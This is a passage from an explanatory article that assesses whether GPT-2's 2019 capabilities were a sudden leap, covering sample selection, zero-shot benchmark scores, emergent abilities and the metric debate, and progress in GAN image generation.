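The eight samples therefore came from about 70 attempts. The low numbers of attempts for Miley Cyrus and *The Lord of the Rings* fit OpenAI's estimate that about half its attempts on familiar topics were reasonable, since at that rate a reasonable sample takes two tries on average. Attempts at the robot Kennedy prompt presumably succeeded much less often.

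Even the selected samples contain mistakes. The unicorns have four horns, and Gimli is in the thick of a battle he has taken no part in. In a footnote, OpenAI admitted to "meta-cherry-picking" because it had also chosen which samples to show, which weakens the first-try labels. OpenAI did not say how many prompts it had tried, but if it had tried 20 and succeeded on the first attempt with 15% of them, it would have had three first-try successes to show.

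### The best of ten

If a share $q$ of a model's samples are good, the chance of finding at least one good sample among $n$ is

$$1 - (1-q)^n$$

This formula assumes that the samples succeed or fail independently.

| Share of good samples | Chance of a good one in 1 try | In 10 tries | In 25 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 99.9% | nearly 100% |
| 20% | 20% | 89% | 99.6% |
| 10% | 10% | 65% | 93% |
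| 5% | 5% | 40% | 72% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 22% |

A model that writes a good page one time in ten can usually produce an impressive demonstration in ten tries. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of ten samples will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean.

Choosing the best samples can make the gap between two models look smaller or larger, depending on whether it is done for both models or only one. If an old model succeeds 10% of the time and a new one 50%, the new model is five times as reliable. Showing the best of ten samples from each makes them look closer, with success rates of 65% and 99.9%. Showing one random sample from the old model and the best of ten from the new one makes the new model look about ten times as reliable, at 99.9% against 10%. People who knew older models from ordinary chatbots and then read the unicorn story were making roughly this second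 comparison.

### What decoding and selection leave unexplained

Radford and colleagues also printed unselected text in the GPT-2 paper. The smallest and largest models continued the same five web pages, both with a $k$ of 40. In the continuation of a page about soldiers in the American Civil War, the smallest model switched partway through to a news report about Russia and Syria. The largest kept producing soldiers' biographies in the right style, though it described a captain as born in 1829 "during the Revolution". In the continuation of a page about Muslim Spain, the smallest model placed the Spanish Empire in the 9th century BC. The largest stayed on the Christian reconquest but gave several wrong dates and invented a king.

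Five pages are only an illustration, and each prompt supplied up to 768 tokens of human writing to build on. Still, with the same rule and no selection, the largest model was noticeably better at staying on topic, though about as inaccurate. It was also inconsistent. Of six unselected continuations of one cake recipe, some were usable instructions and another drifted off topic to a card with kittens on it.

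Users who controlled the model themselves saw the same mixture. John Seabrook, a *New Yorker* journalist quoted by the blog Language Log, found that GPT-2's prose had drifted far from his prompt after he pressed a refresh button three or four times. He also admitted that he had at first overlooked errors, such as a tiny cow, because he had never seen a machine write so fluently.

Copying from the training data explains little of the impression. GPT-2 could reproduce the Gettysburg Address, which appears about 40 times in that data. But Radford and colleagues found that most of its samples shared less than 1% of their eight-word sequences with the training text, compared with a median of 2.6% for genuine web articles.

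Selection probably explains most of why the unicorn story was better than GPT-2's average page on such a strange subject. Radford and colleagues said quality was generally lower on subjects like that. Selection explains much less on familiar subjects, where half of the attempts were reasonable. When Kreps and McCain stopped choosing stories by hand, readers still found the full model's stories fairly credible. And if an older model could write a coherent page only once in a thousand attempts, 25 tries would have just a 2.5% chance of producing one.

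The effect of decoding is harder to discount without a blind test of old and new models using the same decoding rule. Better decoding could have made the older models look considerably less bad. But the rule OpenAI used had been public since May 2018, and when both models used it, the Fusion Model still made weaker use of story prompts than the smallest GPT-2 did.

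## Did the ability to do untrained tasks appear suddenly?

OpenAI trained GPT-2 only to predict the next token, yet it could answer questions about a passage, summarise a news article and translate a little French. Its gains in 2019 were large on tests that closely resemble next-word prediction, but most of its other results were barely usable. Its scores rose gradually with model size. Sudden rises appeared a year later in GPT-3, most clearly in arithmetic, though researchers still disagree about how much of that suddenness comes from the scoring method.

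### Setting a task with a prompt

A user gets a language model to do a task by writing text that the answer would naturally follow. Online, people often put "TL;DR" (too long; didn't read) before a short summary of a long post. A model that has learned this pattern gives high probability to words that summarise the preceding text, which is why OpenAI's "TL;DR:" prompt produced summaries.

GPT-2's training text also contains incidental examples of translation. One page quotes a man who hates the word "perfume" and somewhat prefers the French "parfum". A model that has learned some French will predict the end of that passage better than one that hasn't. Radford and colleagues speculated that a large enough model would learn to do tasks from the examples in its training text, because doing those tasks improves its predictions.

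To test translation, the researchers gave GPT-2 several pairs in the form "English sentence = French sentence", followed by a new English sentence and an equals sign. They counted the first sentence it generated as the translation. For questions about a passage, the prompt was the passage, the conversation so far and "A:". For tests with a fixed list of options, they put each option into the text and took the one that made the text most probable according to GPT-2, so it didn't have to generate an answer.

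GPT-2's average score for summaries fell from 21.4 to 15.0 when the researchers left "TL;DR:" out of the prompt.

### Where GPT-2 broke records

GPT-2 beat earlier systems on three tests that need only a single word or a choice between given options. LAMBADA asks for the last word of a sentence that people can complete only after reading at least 50 tokens of context. The Children's Book Test removes a word from a story and offers ten candidates. A Winograd schema is a sentence with an ambiguous pronoun, such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", where the reader has to work out what "it" refers to. OpenAI listed the scores alongside those of people:

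| Test | Earlier record | GPT-2 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | 59.2% | 63.2% | over 95% |
| Children's Book Test, common nouns | 85.7% | 93.3% | 96% |
| Children's Book Test, names | 82.3% | 89.1% | 92% |
| Winograd schemas | 63.7% | 70.7% | over 92% |

The size of the gain on LAMBADA depends on the comparison. GPT-2 at first scored 52.7%, below the record, because it often chose a word that could continue the sentence but not end it. The researchers then barred it from choosing very common words, which raised its score to 63.2%. That was 4 points above the earlier record, set by a model that was also helped by a restriction, since it could choose only words that appeared in the passage. The best language model without that restriction had scored 19%, more than 30 points below even GPT-2's first score.

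The Winograd test has only 273 questions, so a 7-point gain means about 19 more correct answers. Copying from the training text explains little of GPT-2's improvement. Radford and colleagues found only one Winograd question whose answer GPT-2 could have seen in that text, and when they excluded every LAMBADA passage that overlapped with it, GPT-2's LAMBADA score fell by only 0.3 points.

All of these tests are slightly different forms of next-word prediction, so a model with much lower perplexity should do better on them. GPT-2's gains here are probably the same advance that its perplexity scores already showed.

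### Where the results were barely usable

GPT-2 did much worse when it had to infer the task from the prompt and then write an answer. The scores below measure word overlap with human-written answers, summaries or translations, except for the factual questions, where the answer had to match exactly.

| Task | GPT-2 | Simple comparison | Specialised systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage (CoQA) | 55 | – | nearly 89 |
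| News summaries | 21.4 | 21.0 (three random sentences from the article) | 32.8 |
| English to French | 5 | slightly above 5 (replacing each word separately) | – |
| French to English | 11.5 | – | 33.5 |
| Factual questions (Natural Questions) | 4.1% | 1.0% (the commonest answer to each type of question) | 30–50% |

GPT-2's best result of these was on CoQA. It matched or beat three of four baseline systems that had trained on more than 127,000 questions and answers, without training on any of them itself. But the researchers found that it often seemed to use simple tricks, such as answering a "who" question with any name from the passage.

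The summaries looked like summaries but got details wrong, such as how many cars had been in a crash. They scored barely higher than three random sentences from the article, and well below its first three sentences.

The translation scores surprised the researchers because they had tried to remove pages in other languages from the training text. Only about 10 megabytes of French remained, roughly a five-hundredth of what researchers normally used to train translation systems without translated examples. A score of 11.5 is impressive for a model that wasn't trained specifically to translate, but the translations were still poor.

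GPT-2 could not look anything up when it answered factual questions, whereas the specialised systems searched through documents. Alec Radford, who thought of himself as good at trivia, tried 100 of the questions under the same conditions as GPT-2. He scored himself 17 out of 100, including three he missed but felt he should have got right. The probability GPT-2 assigned to an answer was a useful guide to whether it was correct. Of the 1% of answers it assigned the highest probability, 63.1% were correct.

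Radford and colleagues judged GPT-2's performance without fine-tuning "still far from use-able" in practice. GPT-2 did most of these tasks badly, so they could be evidence of a jump in 2019 only in the sense that it could do them at all.

### Earlier signs

Even that was not entirely new. In 2017, OpenAI researchers trained a recurrent network to predict the next character of Amazon reviews, without labels showing which reviews were positive or negative. They found that a single value inside the network tracked this difference.

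In 2018, Trinh and Le used language models on Winograd schemas by replacing the ambiguous pronoun with each candidate noun and checking which version was more probable. Radford and colleagues used the same method for GPT-2, so its higher score on that test reflects a better model rather than a new kind of ability. Trinh and Le got their best results by training on web pages selected for their similarity to the test, while GPT-2's training text was general.

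GPT-1 also had some ability to do untrained tasks. To classify a film review, its developers added "very" to the end and compared the probabilities of "positive" and "negative". Its scores on several such tests rose steadily during training. Radford and colleagues also credit a 2018 model by Liu and others, which had learned to translate names between languages while training to write Wikipedia articles. That year, McCann and others trained one model on ten tasks, each written as a question in ordinary English.

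With GPT-2, a single model attempted all these tasks without being trained for any of them. It is hard to say how many years of progress this represents. Hardly anyone had tested earlier language models on summaries or translation in this way, so there is no trend in earlier scores to extend. GPT-1's developers could have tried "TL;DR:" in 2018, and if they had, GPT-2's summaries might have looked like a modest improvement.

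### Gains across GPT-2's four sizes

A jump with model size is easier to check, because Radford and colleagues reported some scores for all four models.

| Parameters | LAMBADA | Children's Book Test, nouns | Children's Book Test, names |
|---|---|---|---|
| 117 million | 46.0% | 87.7% | 83.4% |
| 345 million | 55.5% | 92.4% | 87.1% |
| 762 million | 60.1% | 93.5% | 88.0% |
| 1,542 million | 63.2% | 93.3% | 89.1% |

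Scores did not jump suddenly among the largest models. On LAMBADA, each doubling in model size added about 6 points at first, then 4, then 3. On the common-noun part of the Children's Book Test, the largest model scored very slightly lower than the second largest. Even the smallest model, no larger than GPT-1, broke both of that test's records. Those records dated from 2016, so they may have been easy to beat by 2019.

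Factual questions followed a different pattern. The smallest model answered about 0.8% correctly, no better than the 1.0% that comes from always giving the most common answer. The largest model, thirteen times the size, answered about 4.1% correctly. Radford and colleagues noted that language models only begin to beat trivial methods at question answering and translation once they are large enough. Researchers later called this pattern emergence, but the rise in accuracy here was not much of a jump for such a large increase in size.

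### What GPT-3 added

GPT-3's prompts could hold 2,048 tokens, twice as many as GPT-2's, which was enough for 10 to 100 worked examples on most tasks. Brown and colleagues repeated most of GPT-2's tests. GPT-2's translation and factual-question scores should be compared with the few-shot column, since its prompts for those tests also contained examples.

| Test | GPT-2 | GPT-3, no examples | GPT-3, few-shot |
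|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | 63.2% | 76.2% | 86.4% |
| Winograd schemas | 70.7% | 88.3% | 88.6% |
| CoQA | 55 | 81.5 | 85.0 |
| English to French | 5 | 25.2 | 32.6 |
| French to English | 11.5 | 21.2 | 39.2 |
| Factual questions | 4.1% | 14.6% | 29.9% |

These are much bigger improvements than GPT-2 had made on such tasks, and several made a previously impractical ability useful. On French to English, GPT-3 beat the best score Brown and colleagues could find for a system trained on translated sentences, though they suspected stronger systems existed. Some of the gain in translation came from GPT-3's training text, 7% of which was in languages other than English. The training text also contained some of the Winograd schemas, but this seems to have had little effect on the score.

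Scores from the smaller versions of GPT-3 suggest most of these abilities grew steadily. On LAMBADA without examples, the version with 1.3 billion parameters scored 63.6%, almost the same as GPT-2. Microsoft's Turing-NLG, with 17 billion parameters, had scored 68.0% before GPT-3 reached 76.2%. Few-shot scores on the factual questions rose at every size, from 1.7% for the smallest model to 9.7% at 1.3 billion parameters and 21.0% at 13 billion.

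Larger models also gained more from examples. Brown and colleagues rewrote LAMBADA as a fill-in-the-blank exercise and put several completed items in the prompt. This lowered the smallest model's score by about 20 points and raised the largest model's by 10. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) described GPT-2 as mostly lacking the ability to do tasks from a few examples or none. That fairly describes how useful GPT-2 was, but the scores at intermediate sizes suggest a less abrupt change.

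GPT-3 also had clear failures. On SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, it averaged 71.8, slightly above a fine-tuned BERT (69.0) but far below the record of 89.0. In one of those tests, Word in Context, the task is to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 scored 49.4%, no better than guessing.

### Arithmetic

GPT-3's arithmetic scores rose much more suddenly. Brown and colleagues wrote 2,000 random problems of each type, such as "What is 48 plus 76?", and put 50 solved problems in each prompt. An answer counted only if it was exactly right. The table compares two of these tests with trivia questions and with a puzzle in which the model has to recover a word with stray symbols between its letters, as in "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n". All scores are few-shot.

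| Parameters | Trivia questions | Stray symbols | Two-digit addition | Three-digit addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 7.0% | 0.1% | 2.0% | 0.15% |
| 350 million | 16.3% | 0.3% | 4.1% | 0.45% |
| 760 million | 26.5% | 2.2% | 3.5% | 0.30% |
| 1.3 billion | 32.1% | 4.2% | 4.5% | 0.55% |
| 2.7 billion | 42.3% | 6.6% | 8.9% | 0.75% |
| 6.7 billion | 51.6% | 11.0% | 11.9% | 0.90% |
| 13 billion | 57.5% | 27.3% | 55.5% | 8.4% |
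| 175 billion | 71.2% | 67.2% | 100% | 80.4% |

Someone who had seen only the first six rows would probably have predicted that GPT-3 would be good at trivia and very bad at three-digit addition.

The model probably hadn't memorized the answers to the three-digit problems. Brown and colleagues searched the training text for these problems and found only 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. Many of the model's mistakes were also typical of calculation, such as not carrying a 1.

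Part of the apparent leap comes from the choice of model sizes. Most rows in the table are about one doubling apart, but the last two are nearly four doublings apart. A version with 50 billion parameters might have scored somewhere in between on three-digit addition, which would make the rise look less sudden. The gap between sizes doesn't explain the jump in two-digit addition, which went from 11.9% to 55.5% in a single doubling.

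Any jump in arithmetic ability came with GPT-3 in 2020, not in 2019. The version of GPT-3 closest in size to GPT-2 got fewer than one in 20 two-digit additions right, so GPT-2 probably could not add either.

### Emergent abilities

Wei, Tay and colleagues collected dozens of similar cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They call an ability emergent if smaller models don't have it and larger models do. Scores stay close to what guessing would give until the model reaches some size, then climb well above that level. Nobody can therefore predict such an ability by extending the scores of smaller models.

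One of their examples is MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects. Models with up to about 10 billion parameters did no better than guessing on average, while models with 70 to 280 billion did far better. Another example is Word in Context. GPT-3 failed this test, and Brown and colleagues suggested that its left-to-right design might be the problem and that a model reading in both directions might do better. Google's PaLM, which had 540 billion parameters and kept the left-to-right design, later passed the test.

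The model size at which an ability appears varies between model families. On a mixed arithmetic test, GPT-3 improved sharply at 13 billion parameters, but Google's LaMDA did so only at 68 billion. A 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM beat chance on 14 tasks where GPT-3 and a LaMDA model more than twice its size had scored near chance. Wei and colleagues suggest that better training data and differences in design may be the reasons. A forecast based on one family's threshold could therefore be badly wrong for another.

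### The objection from the choice of metric

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these leaps come from the scoring. Their argument starts from a scaling law in which the model's prediction error per token, $L$, falls smoothly as the number of parameters, $N$, grows:

$$L(N) = \left(\frac{N}{c}\right)^{\alpha}$$

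Here $c$ is a positive constant and $\alpha$ is negative. The probability of getting one token right is then $p = e^{-L(N)}$, which rises smoothly. But if an answer counts only when all $k$ of its tokens are right, the chance of success is about $p^k$, assuming that the tokens are right or wrong independently.

For an answer of ten tokens, this gives:

| Chance that each token is right | Average number of tokens right | Chance that the whole answer is right |
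|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 6 | 0.006 |
| 0.70 | 7 | 0.03 |
| 0.80 | 8 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 9 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 0.90 |

As accuracy per token rises from 0.80 to 0.95, the average number of correct tokens goes up by only 1.5, while the share of correct answers goes from about one in nine to three in five. Small tests make the change look even sharper. A model in the first row has a 74% chance of getting nothing right on a test of 50 questions, in which case it would seem to lack the ability.

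Multiple-choice tests have a different kind of threshold. A model gets full marks on a question if it assigns the highest probability to the right option, and no marks otherwise. With two options, raising the right option's probability from 10% to 49% doesn't change the score, but a further rise to 51% earns full marks.

To test the idea, Schaeffer and colleagues had four sizes of GPT-3 multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. When they counted only perfect answers, performance on longer answers made the familiar jump as model size increased. When they instead counted how many tokens they would have to change to correct each answer, the same outputs improved smoothly with size. With more test questions, they found that even the smallest model did better than chance.

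They also looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks that was the source of many reported cases. Over 92% of the emergent abilities that Wei had identified there appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice. The researchers also deliberately made small image-recognition networks seem to gain an ability suddenly. The networks improved steadily at classifying single images, but the leap appeared when the researchers gave credit only for getting a whole set of images right.

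This is strong evidence that the scoring method can create a leap, but weaker evidence that it created all of them. The four GPT-3 models had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, so a sharp change between the last two sizes could look like a smooth line on a graph.

Two-digit addition is also hard to explain by compounding alone, because the answers have at most three digits. If the model had to get three digits right independently, a score of 11.9% would imply 49% accuracy per digit, and 55.5% would imply 82%. Accuracy per digit would still have jumped 33 points in one doubling, after rising only about 4 points in the previous step. With fewer digits, the jump would be larger. The probability the model gave to the correct digit could still have risen smoothly, since each digit is scored only as right or wrong. Testing that would require the model's probabilities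 as well as its answers.

Schaeffer and colleagues say that some of the reported emergent abilities look like products of the analysis, but they don't rule out that language models can have such abilities. They also say they know of no study of whether human judgement has thresholds of this kind. That gap matters for text quality, because a reader who stops reading a page at the first absurd sentence has such a threshold.

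### When only the whole answer counts

Jason Wei replied that in arithmetic only the right answer matters. Partial credit makes some sense, since, as *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* (Quanta Magazine, 2024) points out, 376 is a much better answer to 100 plus 278 than −9.34. But a shopkeeper who needs the exact total can use neither answer, and a program with one wrong line may not run at all. For such tasks the jump in usefulness is real, even if the underlying improvement is smooth.

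In the same article, the computer scientist Tianshi Li objected that Schaeffer and colleagues had not shown how to tell in advance which scores would rise abruptly, or when. A smooth measure helps forecasters only if they can also use it to predict at what point the ability will become usable. Wei and colleagues had already run into this problem on six BIG-Bench tasks. Prediction error was falling in small models whose scores were still close to chance, but this didn't let the researchers predict where the scores would rise sharply.

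Smooth measures can also mislead. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du and colleagues, 2024) criticises the Brier score, which Schaeffer and colleagues had used to remove the leaps from some multiple-choice tasks. The score adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the correct values (1 for the right option, 0 for the others), so lower is better. Suppose a test has four options, each correct equally often. A model that always gives 70% to the first option and 10% to each of the others has an average Brier score of 1.02. One that always gives 25% to each option scores 0.75, which is better, although neither model has learned anything about the questions.

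Du and colleagues compared models by their prediction error in pretraining instead of their size. On MMLU and a similar set of Chinese exams, models did no better than guessing until their error fell below a certain threshold, and the threshold remained under continuous metrics. If that holds generally, some abilities could appear only below a certain perplexity, even if perplexity itself fell smoothly.

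Others doubt that the abilities are separate things. According to *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), Lu and others concluded that the abilities result from a combination of memory, knowledge of language and learning from examples in the prompt. This fits GPT-3's results on word puzzles, which it could rarely solve without examples. It fits addition less well, because the largest GPT-3 got 76.9% of two-digit additions right with no examples, compared with 15.4% for the model with 13 billion parameters.

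### Predicting the next rise

By late 2026, the dispute had shifted from whether the leaps are all real or all illusions to which ones reflect a real change inside the model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, accepts that the choice of metric explains some reported leaps, but also cites several studies that found sharp changes in continuous measures and in models' internal representations during a single training run. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures, including the length of a model's words and the makeup of its vocabulary, changed abruptly at the same time.

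A change during training is also different from a change between models of different sizes. Evidence of one makes the other more plausible, but it doesn't show that GPT-3's ability to add numbers had a similar cause.

*From Approximation to Emergence* points out that an average can also mislead when a test mixes easy and hard questions, because the combined score may appear to have a threshold even though the scores for each group are smoother. It suggests that a claim of emergence should still hold when the metric, the prompt or the group of questions is changed. GPT-3's leap in two-digit addition passes the check on prompts, since it appears with and without examples, but Brown and colleagues did not publish the results needed for the other two checks.

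Forecasting has improved most where researchers can measure very low rates of success. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes a 2024 method called PassUntil, which has a model try a problem repeatedly until it succeeds. A small model that succeeds once in 5,000 tries would score zero on an ordinary test, but PassUntil can measure the difference between it and one that succeeds once in 500. Researchers can then extend the trend in success rates to larger models.

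A 2025 method, loss-to-loss prediction, uses a model's error on one set of texts to predict its error on another. Researchers have used it to extrapolate to models with about 20 times the training compute. By the earlier estimates, training compute grew about 17-fold from GPT-1 to GPT-2, which is just within that range, and about 260-fold from GPT-2 to GPT-3, which is far outside it. Even within that range, predicting when a model will be able to add would also require knowing how low its error must fall first.

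## How did the change compare with progress in image generation?

Image generation also advanced in large steps, and two of the largest came in the sixteen months before GPT-2. The best-known picture of that progress looks much smoother, but it shows only five chosen images and has no scale for measuring the gaps between them. Ian Goodfellow, who invented the generative adversarial network (GAN), posted it on Twitter in January 2019. It is a row of computer-generated faces, one for each year from 2014 to 2018. The first is small, grey and blurred, and the last could pass for a photograph. People shared the row widely as an illustration of steady improvement, and GPT-2 seems sudden by comparison.

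### From digits to portraits

A GAN's generator turns a list of random numbers into an image. Its second network, the discriminator, looks at a mixture of generated images and real photographs, and estimates the probability that each one is real. They train against each other on a single quantity, which the discriminator tries to raise and the generator tries to lower:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}[\ln D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\ln(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

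Here $x$ is a real image, $z$ is the list of random numbers, $G(z)$ is the image the generator makes from $z$, $D$ is the discriminator's probability that an image is real, and $\mathbb{E}$ means an average. If the generator became perfect, the discriminator could do no better than chance at telling real images from generated ones.

Goodfellow told Peter Bauman, in *Ian Goodfellow on Inventing GANs* (2025), that he wrote the first GAN in about an hour one night in 2014, reusing code from an earlier project, and that it produced recognisable handwritten digits within two minutes. Photographs were much harder. *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks* (Radford, Metz and Chintala, 2015) described the early GAN images as noisy and incomprehensible. (Alec Radford was later lead author of the GPT-1 and GPT-2 papers.) The 2015 paper introduced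 DCGAN, which used convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole picture. DCGAN also kept the values inside the networks within a steady range, which stopped the generator from producing the same image every time. It could draw plausible bedrooms and faces, but only at 64 by 64 pixels. Goodfellow calls DCGAN the "corner of the hockey stick", which suggests that he saw progress speed up sharply at that point.

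In October 2017, *Progressive Growing of GANs for Improved Quality, Stability, and Variation*, by Karras, Aila and colleagues, raised the resolution to 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. Their Progressive GAN, built mostly at Nvidia, started training on images of 4 by 4 pixels. The researchers then repeatedly added layers that doubled the resolution, fading each one in gradually to avoid disrupting what the network had already learned. This let the generator learn the general layout of a face before fine details such as eyelashes. Its celebrity portraits had 256 times as many pixels as DCGAN's faces.

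Nvidia's StyleGAN followed in December 2018, introduced in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks*. An ordinary generator takes in random numbers at its first layer and builds the image from them. StyleGAN starts from a learned, fixed pattern and uses the random numbers to set a "style" at each layer. It also adds separate random noise at every layer. According to *Face editing with GAN* (2022), a review of the field, this design separates many features of a face and improves the images. The review lists 26.2 million parameters for StyleGAN's generator and 23.1 million for a traditional one, so very little of the improvement can have come from size.

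Judged by resolution alone, nearly all the progress in Goodfellow's row of faces would fall between 2015 and 2017, and none between 2017 and 2018.

### Two automatic scores

Most GANs don't assign probabilities to images, so they have no equivalent of perplexity. Researchers instead relied on two scores that use Inception, a network trained to sort photographs into the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet collection.

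The Inception Score is high when the classifier is confident about what each generated image shows, and when the images as a whole cover many categories:

$$\text{IS} = \exp\left(\mathbb{E}_{x}\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(y \mid x)\,\|\,p(y)\big)\right)$$

Here $p(y \mid x)$ is the classifier's set of probabilities for image $x$, $p(y)$ is the average of those probabilities over all generated images, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far apart the two are. If the classifier were certain about every image and the images were spread evenly over 100 categories, the score would be 100. If it were certain that every image showed a lemon, the score would be 1. But a generator could get the maximum score by repeating one perfect picture for each category.

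Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares generated images with real ones. It takes the features the classifier computes inside the network, before it settles on a category, and compares their averages and their spread:

$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \text{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

The $\mu$ terms are the average features of real ($r$) and generated ($g$) images, the $\Sigma$ terms describe how the features vary together, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Identical sets of features score 0. Unlike the Inception Score, FID gets worse when a generator's images are too alike.

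Both scores depend on the set of images, so records on different sets don't form one series. Progressive GAN set a record Inception Score of 8.80 in 2017 on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten categories. That score can't be compared with the much higher ones that other GANs reached on ImageNet a year later.

### BigGAN

ImageNet was the closest thing image generation had to an open domain, because a generator had to draw everything from dogs to French horns. In *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis*, Brock, Donahue and Simonyan (2018) built BigGAN by enlarging SA-GAN, which held the record, in stages. The table shows the record at 128 by 128 pixels, with their changes added one after another.

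| Model | Date | Inception Score (higher is better) | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SN-GAN | February 2018 | 36.8 | 27.6 |
| SA-GAN | May 2018 | 52.5 | 18.7 |
| SA-GAN with 8 times as many images per training step | September 2018 | 76.9 | 12.4 |
| … and layers 50% wider | September 2018 | 93.0 | 9.5 |
| … and several changes to the design (BigGAN) | September 2018 | 99.3 | 8.5 |
| … and truncated sampling | September 2018 | 166.3 | 9.6 |

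The Inception Score more than tripled in four months. Measured in logarithms, about half of that rise came from using more images per step and wider layers, and only about 6% came from changes to the design. The increase in scale accounted for nearly all of the improvement in FID.

The other 45% of the rise in Inception Score came from a change in how BigGAN is sampled. A GAN normally draws its random numbers from a bell curve. Brock and colleagues redrew any number that fell too far from the middle, so the generator always started from typical values. The images then looked better on average but were less varied. *Training language GANs from Scratch* (2019) likens this "truncation trick" to lowering the temperature of a language model, which also makes the samples in a demonstration look better on average but vary less.

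The headline score was also partly a choice. Brock and colleagues set the truncation so that BigGAN's Inception Score matched that of real photographs. With stronger truncation the same model reached 206, well above the real photographs, while its FID rose to 25 because the images had become so alike. (A deeper version that they added later had an FID of 7.4 at about the same Inception Score as the original.)

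Working out how far ahead of trend BigGAN was, in the same way as for GPT-2, gives these results:

| Scale | Ahead of trend without truncation | With truncation |
|---|---|---|
| Inception Score | 5 months | 18 months |
| Logarithm of Inception Score | 1 month | 6 months |
| FID | 1 month behind | 1 month behind |
| Logarithm of FID | 2 months | 1 month |

These figures are smaller than the one to three years estimated for GPT-2, but they rest on a trend of two results, three months apart. Progress may have been unusually fast in early 2018. If the normal pace was half as fast, the 6-month lead in the table would become 15 months. The ImageNet scores fit either a jump in image generation five months before GPT-2 or a faster trend that began before BigGAN.

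Scaling up also caused problems that OpenAI did not report for GPT-2. BigGAN's training eventually collapsed, and the researchers had to use copies of the model saved shortly before. They could prevent the collapse, but the images were then much worse. Widening the network's layers beyond a certain point didn't help on ImageNet, but it did on a private Google collection of 292 million images, where two increases in width lowered FID from 23.5 to 18.8 and then to 13.8. As with language models, larger networks seem to have needed more data to produce better results.

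BigGAN was much better at some subjects than others. Dogs were easy because ImageNet contains many of them and their fur is mostly texture, while crowds were hard because they are rarer and look wrong unless many parts fit together.

### Can people spot the fakes?

Image researchers compared models of different ages in the same experiment, which nobody did for text. Two months after GPT-2 appeared, *HYPE* (Zhou, Gordon and colleagues, 2019) tested six GANs by asking people recruited on Mechanical Turk to classify images as real or fake. Half of the images were real. To qualify, each person had to correctly classify at least 65% of the real images and at least 65% of the fake ones.

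In the timed test, each image was followed by distorted patterns to wipe out any afterimage. The first image appeared for 500 milliseconds. Later ones appeared more briefly when the person kept correctly telling real images from generated ones, and for longer after mistakes, within limits of 100 and 1,000 milliseconds. The score is the exposure time at which people settled, so a more convincing model scores higher. In the untimed test, people looked at 50 real and 50 generated images for as long as they liked. The score is the percentage they got wrong, so guessing would give 50%.

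These results are for faces of 64 by 64 pixels, with 30 people per model in each test. StyleGAN used its own form of truncation.

| Model | Date | Timed test | Untimed test |
|---|---|---|---|
| WGAN-GP | spring 2017 | about 100 ms (the minimum) | 3.8% |
| BEGAN | spring 2017 | about 100 ms (the minimum) | 10.0% |
| Progressive GAN | October 2017 | 364 ms | 40.3% |
| StyleGAN | December 2018 | 439 ms | 50.7% |

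Progressive GAN made by far the largest step, from 10% to 40% in about seven months. This is hard to convert into years of progress because the two earlier models came out at almost the same time and so give no trend. They also may not have been the best available in 2017. Still, this is better evidence of an abrupt change than any that human readers have provided for GPT-2. The change came mainly from a new training method.

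StyleGAN was less convincing when people could see the detail. On faces of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, people were wrong 27.6% of the time with truncation and 19.0% without it, and the exposure times fell to 363 and 241 milliseconds. Allowing for guesses, people could tell whether a face was real or fake nearly half the time, even with truncation. The last face in Goodfellow's row is a good example of what StyleGAN could do, but an attentive person could often tell that such faces were fake.

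The human scores also cast doubt on the automatic ones. Across the six sets of faces, Zhou and colleagues found almost no correlation between FID and the untimed score (−0.03, where −1 would be ideal). Truncation made StyleGAN's large faces more convincing to people but worsened their FID from 4.4 to 13.8. The correlation was also weak on ImageNet categories (−0.28). Perplexity tracked human ratings of the chatbot Meena far better, so a record FID is probably a worse guide to how people judge images than a record perplexity is to how they judge text. The 2021 review *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* also considers HYPE more reliable than automatic scores, but lists the difficulty of scaling it up as a major drawback.

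### A face is not a news article

The error rates for images and text may not be directly comparable. Clark and colleagues' readers were wrong about 42% of the time when they judged GPT-2's short texts, and Zhou and colleagues' viewers were wrong about 28% of the time with large StyleGAN faces, which at face value would make GPT-2 more convincing than StyleGAN.

One reason to reject the comparison is that the participants differed. Zhou and colleagues screened theirs for skill and paid them two cents for every correct answer, while Clark and colleagues' readers were untrained. The tests would also measure different things even if the groups were identical.

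StyleGAN's portraits are of one subject in one pose, and GPT-2 would attempt any subject. The range of subjects makes an enormous difference, as the untimed scores for BigGAN with truncation show:

| Subject | Images that people got wrong |
|---|---|
| Samoyed dogs | 19.9% |
| Lemons | 18.4% |
| Libraries | 17.4% |
| French horns | 7.3% |
| Baseball players | 1.9% |

A single figure for "images" would depend mostly on how many of the test pictures showed dogs. Zhou and colleagues also mention earlier work in which people could not tell generated handwritten digits from real ones but often recognized the same model's CIFAR-10 pictures as generated. Clark and colleagues found much smaller differences between kinds of text.

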